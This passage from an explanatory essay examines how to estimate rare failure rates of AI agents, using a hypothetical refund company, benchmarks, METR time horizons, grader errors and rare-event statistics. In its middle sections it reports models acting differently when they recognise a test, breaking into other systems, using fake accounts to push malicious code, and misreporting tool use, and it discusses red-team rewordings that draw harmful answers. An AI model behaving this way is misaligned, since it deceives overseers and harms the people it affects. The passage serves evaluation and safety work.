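Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest where the truth might lie between the two bounds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks of about the length where GPT-5 succeeds half the time, it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, the within-task correlation would be about 0.67. At that correlation, 130 runs are equivalent to about 35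 independent trials, which gives a bound of about 8%. Refund results may be correlated differently from results on software tasks near the edge of a model's ability, but this estimate is probably better than assuming independence.

### Success on every attempt

An average success rate can't distinguish an agent that is slightly unreliable everywhere from one that always fails the same tasks. Pass^k can. The makers of τ-bench use the term for the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks:

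pass^k = average of *p*ᵏ

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the usual estimate of its chance of succeeding in all of *k* attempts is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*). This is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if four of five runs succeed, the estimate for two attempts is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

Two hypothetical agents both succeed 90% of the time on average. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the rest.

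| Attempts at the same task | Unreliable everywhere | Always fails the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

The second agent is easier to manage because the company can identify the kind of case the agent gets wrong and give those cases to a clerk. The company can't do this with the first agent, which could fail on any kind of case.

Developers also quote pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With five attempts, the first agent would score 99.999%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can generate five versions of some code and keep one that works, but not to a company whose agent issues refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is issued.

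Pass^k doesn't replace the failure rate in a loss budget. Both agents fail on 10% of cases and, if their failures are equally severe, cost the company the same. Pass^k also describes repeated attempts at one task, whereas a customer who makes five refund requests a year usually makes five different ones. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting all-of-*k* results alongside measures of severity and robustness.

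### METR's time horizons

METR uses a different yardstick, the length of task that an agent can complete. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works. METR runs each agent several times on each task, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and reads off the horizon for a success rate *p*:

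horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Requiring more reliability greatly shortens the horizon. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at a little over one hour.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the one that would match the refund company's tolerance for minor failures. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Putting Opus 4.6's two horizons into the formula anyway gives a 99% horizon of roughly 15 seconds. For one failure in 10,000, it gives less than a hundredth of a second, which is faster than a human can do any task. The curve describes success rates between about 20% and 80% reasonably well, but it isn't useful for estimating rare failures.

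One problem is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time, nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, partly because some research suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. That curve has no horizon for a failure rate of one in 10,000 (0.01%), because its failure rate never falls below 0.5%.

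The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard for the model. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

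In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for them. A manager therefore shouldn't assume that a refund case that takes a clerk five minutes is much safer to automate than one that takes twenty.

The horizons are still useful for tracking how fast AI is improving, which is what METR designed them to do. METR did not intend them to certify an agent. The table shows the upper confidence bound that a perfect result on each test would support. METR's task count comes from its January update (METR, 2026).

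| Test | Tasks | Runs | Bound if runs are independent | Bound if only tasks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 26 correct tasks | 26 | 130 | 2.3% | 11% |
| GAIA | 165 | 825 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| METR's task suite | 228 | about 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

If we count only tasks, none of the three evaluations could show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, even with a perfect score. Testing the tolerance for serious errors would take about 130 times as many tasks as METR has. Many of METR's tasks also belong to families of similar tasks, about 80 families in all, so the real upper bound on the failure rate could be higher.

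Newer evaluations have tended to use harder tasks rather than more of them. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 7.6% on the error rate. METR was trying to find the limit of what the model could do, but couldn't because the tasks weren't hard enough.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came close. Such tasks reveal more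 about judgement, but running 30,000 of them is impractical when staff have to read every answer.

### Wrong answer keys

The 24 faulty τ-bench tasks had incorrect answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues, who credit another group with finding the errors, compared results with and without these tasks. Without them, accuracy rose significantly for all agents, and nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better. An incorrect answer key can make an agent look overconfident by marking it wrong on a task that it solved and was sure about.

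τ-bench was a widely used benchmark, and almost half of these tasks were wrong. A refund company that writes its own answer key in a hurry could easily do worse than it expects. If 1% of its answers are wrong, a flawless agent will appear to have a 1% failure rate, which uses up the whole tolerance for minor failures. For serious failures, a single wrong answer among 30,000 would turn a clean pass into an undetermined result.

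Errors in an answer key that make an agent look worse tend to get noticed because the agent's developers complain. But if the key contains the same mistake the agent makes, the agent passes and nobody has a reason to check the key.

Removing bad tasks also shrinks the test. A perfect score on 50 good tasks would have supported an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate, rather than 11%.

### Graders that make mistakes

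A grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether a case was a failure. People are too slow to check hundreds of thousands of cases, so the company will be tempted to use an AI grader. Suppose the grader catches 90% of serious failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good cases. (Both figures are invented, and most managers would be delighted with them.)

If the agent fails at exactly its tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, it has 100 serious failures in a year of 1,000,000 cases. The grader catches 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good cases, or 1%. More than 99% of the 10,089 flagged cases are therefore fine, and the apparent failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

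Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they have a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen. The share of cases flagged is

flagged = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

and rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the refund agent, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.0001, which is correct.

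The formula works only because the example assumes that the company knows the false alarm rate exactly. If the company believes the rate is 0.98% when it is 1%, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.2 in 10,000. If it believes the rate is 1.02%, the formula gives a negative failure rate. Estimating the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require people to check the grader's verdict on about 3.8 million good cases. Checking 30,000 cases by hand without the grader would be much less work.

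Even when the company knows both rates, chance can make the corrected figure unreliable. A 30,000-case test would contain about three serious failures and 300 false alarms, and the number of false alarms could easily be 34 higher or lower, which is far more than the number of serious failures. The correction works well for minor failures, where the true rate is about as high as the false alarm rate, but not when false alarms greatly outnumber failures.

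A better method for serious failures is to have people recheck every flagged case. In the 30,000-case test, they would recheck about 300 cases, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false alarms, and missed failures are the only remaining error. With a 90% catch rate, the company needs about 33,300 trials without a confirmed failure instead of 30,000, only about 11% more.

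The catch rate then matters most, and it is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90% of failures, the company could plant 29 known failures and require the grader to catch them all. But the company can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of. A grader built on the same model as the agent may also misread the returns policy in the same way, and so could miss nearly all the resulting failures.

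The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated monitor to look for cheating by agents. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified. It describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may still have missed some cases.

Serious incidents can be hard to find in a large set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because the search had overlooked some transcripts with internet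 access. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no more incidents as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts, so any incident in them would have been missed.

Calculating a failure rate from these incidents would also be a mistake. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The first figure includes a great many transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything. Pan and colleagues point out more generally that a count of failures can be turned into a rate only if someone also records the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities to fail.

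### Test cases and live cases

Even a perfectly graded test measures the failure rate only on the test cases. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.2% of simple cases and 5% of complicated ones (invented figures again). If a tenth of the test cases are complicated, the agent's failure rate in the test is 0.68%, within the 1% tolerance. If three-tenths of real cases are complicated, its failure rate in use is 1.64%, which exceeds the tolerance.

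The company can correct for this by measuring the failure rate for each type of case and weighting each rate by how common that type is in practice. It can't do so for types that the test leaves out, and anyone who writes test cases from imagination will miss some of what customers do.

The gap between tests and real work seems to be large for current models. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can check the result. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks one part of it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None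 met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% time horizons people project from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections and the measurements cover different kinds of task, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. But all the evidence suggests that a refund manager should expect an agent to fail more often in use than on a public benchmark.

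This may affect refunds less than research, because refund work is repetitive and the company has records of past cases. A random sample of last year's cases would be far more representative than cases its staff invented, but it would miss any products and scams that have appeared since.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A company could have a second model check the first model's written reasoning for signs of this, but such checks may be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release tests of models.

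A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, which use tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

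Even specialists can disagree about why newer models behave better in tests. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested.

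The bias can also go the other way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. They advise against excusing an attack on the grounds that the model thought its target was imaginary, since Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

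If the refund company's agent recognises some test cases as tests, in the worst case it never fails on those, and only the other cases count as evidence. If it recognised 43% of 30,000 cases, a test with no failures would support a bound on the failure rate of 1 in 5,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognised 90%, the bound would be 1 in 1,000.

This is very pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misreads a returns policy will presumably misread it whether or not it suspects a test. A copy of a genuine refund request also gives it little reason to suspect one. The worry is more serious for failures that involve something like a choice, such as getting around a restriction to finish a case. These failures are also the most likely to fall in the severe class, where the company already has the least evidence.

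### Evidence that expires

All these figures apply to only one version of an agent. Pan and colleagues recommend that the company retest the parts that any change affects. Engineers can often identify those parts in ordinary software, but this is much harder with a language model. The Princeton group found that rewording a request without changing its meaning lowered some agents' success rates, so the earlier figures may no longer apply after a manager makes even minor edits to an agent's instructions.

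Suppliers also replace models quickly. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, the refund company could finish its longer, ten-week test for serious failures shortly before the next model is released.

The evidence can also become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because databases move, suppliers change their data formats, and customers find new ways to cheat. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want evaluators to rerun their tests at regular intervals and vary the conditions each time.

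Retesting can take less work than the first test. The company can run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 cases and have people check only the cases that the two handle differently. If they differ on 2% of cases, people check 600 cases instead of 30,000. Where both versions take the same actions, the new one fails only if the old one did. The company still needs good evidence about the old version, which must have been well within its tolerance to leave room for any failures the new one adds. An agent that only just passed its first test will need the full test again.

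## Estimating failures too rare to observe in testing

Directly testing whether the refund agent meets its severe tolerance of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials, nearly all of them on cases where a severe failure was unlikely. Statistical methods can estimate the rate of rare events from far fewer trials, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to language models. Each method replaces the missing trials with an assumption, so the company has to decide whether that assumption holds for its own agent.

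### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river records. It works because, under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like.

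Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to AI. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it handles correctly 999 times may go wrong on the thousandth. The chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability, *p*. Jones and colleagues measure *p* for every request in a test set and convert it to a score:

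score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, each plotted against the logarithm of its rarity (the share of requests that score at least as high). Extending the line gives an estimate of the score for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

Suppose the refund company tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% each fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the single riskiest fails once in 1,000. (All figures for the refund company are invented.) On a straight line through these two points, −ln *p* falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then fail 0.6% of the time, the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%, and the riskiest of a million about 5%, although no request in the test failed more than 0.1% of the time. To estimate the overall failure rate, the company would have to average the forecast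 over all requests, because these percentages apply only to the riskiest one.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all designed to get instructions out of a model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 queries. When made from 1,000 queries, those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

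If forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, the company would want a forecast of 1 in 100 million before it believed that the agent met a tolerance of 1 in 10 million.

Measuring *p* is also harder for an agent. In most of the experiments, the researchers looked for one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could read directly from the model. A wrong refund can happen in many ways, so the company would have to run each request repeatedly, and it couldn't tell from 100 runs whether a request fails once in 10,000 attempts or never. A smaller experiment did use repeated runs, 100 to 500 per query, and its forecasts were still fairly accurate.

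The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that live requests come from the same population as the test requests. Jones and colleagues tested it on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, but didn't test it against attackers who adapt.

### Testing the risky cases more often

Importance sampling deliberately fills the test with cases that are likely to fail, then corrects for having done so. The estimator is

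estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

summing over the *N* cases in the test. Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if case *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't, *p*ᵢ is the probability of drawing that case in real work, and *q*ᵢ is the probability of drawing it in the test. A failure in a case that the test includes 5,000 times too often therefore counts for only one five-thousandth as much.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 refund cases is a bulk refund to a corporate customer, and that the agent has a severe failure in 1 in 1,000 of those and never in any other case. Its true rate is exactly the tolerance, 1 in 10 million. The company tests 10,000 cases and makes half of them bulk refunds. It should see about five severe failures, each with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

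(5 × 0.0002) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 million

A random sample of 10,000 cases would have contained about one bulk refund and almost certainly no severe failure.

The saving is just as large if the company wants an upper bound. If the agent completes 3,000 bulk refunds without a severe failure, its severe failure rate on bulk refunds is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Provided that severe failures can't happen on any other task, its overall rate is below 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, a bound that would otherwise take 30 million trials.

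Now suppose that they can. The agent sometimes reads yen as dollars, which causes a severe failure in 1 in 1,000 foreign-currency refunds, and these refunds make up 1 in 1,000 real cases. The true rate is now 1.1 in a million, eleven times the tolerance. But the company didn't think of currencies, so only about five of its 10,000 test cases involve one. If none of the five fails, which is 99.5% likely, the estimate stays at about 1 in 10 million.

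If one of the five fails, its weight is about 2 and the estimate jumps to roughly 1 in 5,000. A false alarm by the grader on an ordinary case would do the same. Statisticians call the estimator unbiased because its average over many repetitions is correct, but the company will run the test only once and will almost certainly get the reassuring answer.

### Low-probability estimation inside a model

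The company has to estimate how common each type of refund case is, but researchers can calculate the equivalent figures for a language model exactly, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might produce.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a deliberately simple version of the problem. Wu and Hilton fed random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or scraps of Python code, to three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a chosen token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top prediction. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured using 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

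They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the chosen token, with activation extrapolation, which did not need to find any. Activation extrapolation recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to them, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the token. The better version of this method split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Combining them this way is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

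Importance sampling gave the best estimates, though both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because a search can fail completely. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts it treats as independent are not fully independent. For a severe failure, a company would usually prefer an estimate that is too high to an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also note that Wu and Hilton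 adjusted their raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a company would not have.

Newer studies examine answers that people might worry about. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made an unsafe version of each of five open models by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same request. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which provides little evidence about accuracy at much lower rates.

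Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion by training the unsafe version instead. They tested their method on events whose true probability they could calculate by other means, such as a given token appearing anywhere in the next 50. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method used over 800 times less computing power.

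The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens all had to appear, in any order, the reduction in computing power was at most elevenfold, and for the more common combinations plain sampling used less. An agent's severe failure is probably more like the three-token case than the single-token one, since it may require several actions.

The problem of the forgotten yen can recur here, because training may teach the unsafe version one way to fail while making others less likely. The estimate will then look stable but be too low. Yang and colleagues track how much the weights vary during training, but concede that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

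These methods require access to the model's weights or activations, so a company that rents its model can't use them, although its supplier could. None of these studies tested an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and outputs of up to 50 tokens, partly because checking the estimates takes so much computing power. A refund case with 20 actions is far longer than 50 tokens.

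### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Importance sampling depends on a good guess about where failures lie, while splitting works towards them in stages. It starts a batch of trials, discards those that make little progress towards a failure, copies those that make the most, and continues from the copies. If the best tenth go forward at each stage, then after *m* stages

estimated rate = 0.1ᵐ × share of the final batch that fail

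If there are six stages and a tenth of the final batch fails, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10 million. With 1,000 trials in each batch, the estimate takes 7,000 trials.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used a version of splitting to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories would give a toxic continuation of a story about a girl and an old cabinet. Plain sampling, with more than a million samples, gave an estimate of about 1 in 81,000. The splitting method used 14,336 samples. It paused the unfinished stories at intervals, grouped similar ones, and gave each group about the same number of continuations, adjusting the weights so that no group counted for more than its real share.

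The results depended heavily on how the stories were grouped. With groups based on the model's internal activations, and later on a toxicity score, the average over 40 runs was within 5% of the plain-sampling figure, but the spread across single runs was larger than the estimate itself. With random groups, 91% of runs returned zero, which is worse than plain sampling, which would return zero about 84% of the time with the same budget. Good grouping roughly halved the number of samples needed, a much smaller gain than Yang and colleagues report for single tokens.

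A company can apply splitting to a rented model if it splits on the requests instead. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only the models' answers. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models for extremely long answers, and also tested the open models for extremely repetitive ones. They could estimate a probability with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts were strings of tokens that a formula produced from random numbers, and don't resemble what customers write. They warn that their probabilities are not "estimates of deployment prevalence".

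Splitting suits answer length because an answer can be slightly too long before it becomes much too long. Many agent failures, such as deleting a database, have no intermediate stage. The refund company could measure progress by the size of an overpayment, but it would then be assuming that the agent's million-dollar errors resemble its thousand-dollar ones. That assumption doesn't fit errors such as reading yen as dollars very well.

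### Multiplying the rates of commoner steps

The company could also break a severe failure into steps by hand. Suppose a million-dollar loss requires three things to go wrong:

| Step | Rate |
|---|---|
| The agent orders a hugely excessive payment | 1 in 1,000 cases |
| The payment check fails to stop it | 1 in 100 of those payments |
| The bank reconciliation misses it before the money leaves | 1 in 100 of those that pass the check |

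Multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10 million. Failures at each step are common enough to observe in testing. To be 95% confident in all three limits, the company needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which takes roughly 4,100 trials without a failure for the agent and 410 for each of the two controls. The total is about 4,900 trials, compared with 30 million to test the combined rate directly.

The second and third rates are conditional, meaning that they apply only to payments that have already got past the earlier steps. The correct formula is

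P(loss) = P(error) × P(check misses | error) × P(reconciliation misses | error and check misses)

If the company tests the reconciliation on a random set of excessive payments, it may overestimate how many the reconciliation catches among those the check has missed. Suppose the check and the reconciliation both use the same faulty table of exchange rates. The reconciliation may catch 99% of excessive payments overall but only half of those the check has missed. The true rate of severe failures is then 1 in 200,000, fifty times the tolerance, and the company should expect five a year, costing $5 million.

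Measuring the last rate reliably requires payments that actually slipped past the check, and only 1 case in 100,000 produces one. Collecting 300 of them, roughly the minimum for showing a miss rate below 1%, would take 30 million cases, so the shortcut would not reduce the amount of testing needed.

The company can avoid this by planting excessive payments, but only of the kinds it has thought of. It can also look for shared causes and remove them, as aircraft engineers do, for example by giving the reconciliation its own source of exchange rates. The multiplication is then more believable, but it still covers only one route to a severe failure, and the total is the sum over every route, including those nobody has listed.

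### Replaying recorded work

A company that already runs an agent can test a new version on recordings of real cases before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour before and after release.

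Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did almost as well overall. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than replay for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replay was most useful when behaviour had changed a lot, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

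The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the refund company predicted 1 serious failure in 100,000 cases, the agent would appear to be well within its tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If that prediction were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be about 1 in 4,800, which exceeds the tolerance.

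Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for chatbots, but agents are harder to replay because their tools have real effects. A replayed refund agent must not actually pay anyone, so the replay has to simulate the payment system.

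The researchers had another AI model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it did so only 11.6% of the time. The same model misbehaved at similar rates in real and simulated sessions.

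Replay also reduces the problem of models recognising tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional evaluations.

The main experiments covered only the next reply, while a refund case continues for many more steps. If the new agent asks the customer a question that the old one never asked, the recording contains no answer. The company could have another model play the customer, but the test would be somewhat less realistic.

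Old recordings also cannot contain situations that arise only because the new agent can do more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

Replay makes the test cases more realistic but doesn't reduce how many the company needs. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, and Williams and colleagues say their method will probably miss it. They suggest combining replay with importance sampling, which would mean choosing riskier conversations and correcting the estimated failure rate for that selection.

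### Red-team results and attackers

Red-teamers are people or programs that try to make a system fail. Suppose they get the refund agent to make a severe error in 40 of 200 attempts. That 20% is the success rate of attacks the testers chose because they expected them to work, not the agent's failure rate in real use. If 1 in 10 million real cases involves such an attack, the failure rate is 1 in 50 million, which is within the severe tolerance. If 1 in 10,000 does, the failure rate is 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times the tolerance.

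Wu and Hilton show that testers can turn a red-teaming method into importance sampling, as long as they can calculate how likely each attack would be in normal use. Testers can calculate this for an experiment with random strings, but nobody knows how likely each attempt to defraud a refund department is.

A red team that finds nothing doesn't prove much about the rate either, since it may have looked in the wrong place. But Jones and colleagues also point out that a determined search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Red-teaming is still the best way to discover kinds of failure that the company hadn't considered, such as the confusion over yen. The company can then estimate how common the triggering cases are and include enough of them in its next test.

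An attacker chooses the request and can keep trying, so even perfect knowledge of past cases wouldn't give a fixed rate for the failures attackers cause. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

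Attackers can also reword a request, and they need to find only one wording that works. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million attempts, but 28% of the time for one rewording of it. Although the lower rate was far too small to check directly, plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings they rated riskiest produced harmful answers sooner.

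The number of attacks also depends on whether they are profitable. A trick that one customer discovers in March could be on a public forum by April, and the agent's failure rate would rise without any change to the agent. The company should therefore exclude failures caused by attacks from its average rate. It can record how many attempts and how much time and access a skilled tester needed to succeed. It can then estimate the loss if many people used the same trick before anyone noticed, and treat this as a stressed loss without assigning it a probability.

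### Which tolerances these methods reach

For the refund company, leaving attackers aside, the position is as follows:

| Severity class | Tolerance | Method that reaches it now | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 100 | Direct testing or replay, with about 300 cases | The cases resemble live work |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 | Direct testing or replay, with about 30,000 cases | The simulated tools also behave like the real ones |
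| Severe | 1 in 10 million | None for the agent as a whole | |

The methods for rare events could reduce the number of trials needed to test the serious tolerance, especially if the company knows which cases are risky. But the company can run 30,000 trials, and the result of testing directly is much easier to defend to a board than one that depends on a fitted line or a set of weights.

Researchers have estimated probabilities below the severe tolerance, even for harmful answers, but they have checked such low estimates only for particular tokens in the output of small models. Even if a supplier could do the same for a full agent, the company could not tell one severe failure in ten years from one a year using an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

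The company can show more about one specific type of severe failure. Suppose ordinary software blocks every payment above $500 except in bulk refunds. A million-dollar payment can then happen only in a bulk refund, so 3,000 bulk-refund trials without a failure would show that the agent makes such payments in fewer than 1 in 10 million cases. The software makes the assumption behind importance sampling true. It does not limit severe failures that don't involve a large payment, such as 20,000 wrong refunds of $50 each.

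## Error budgets for agents in operation

An agent's failure rate can change after testing, so someone has to keep checking it against the tolerances while the agent handles real cases. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, developed a routine for doing this with ordinary software. They give each service an error budget, the number of failures it may have in a given period before a pre-agreed response begins.

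### Indicator, objective, budget and policy

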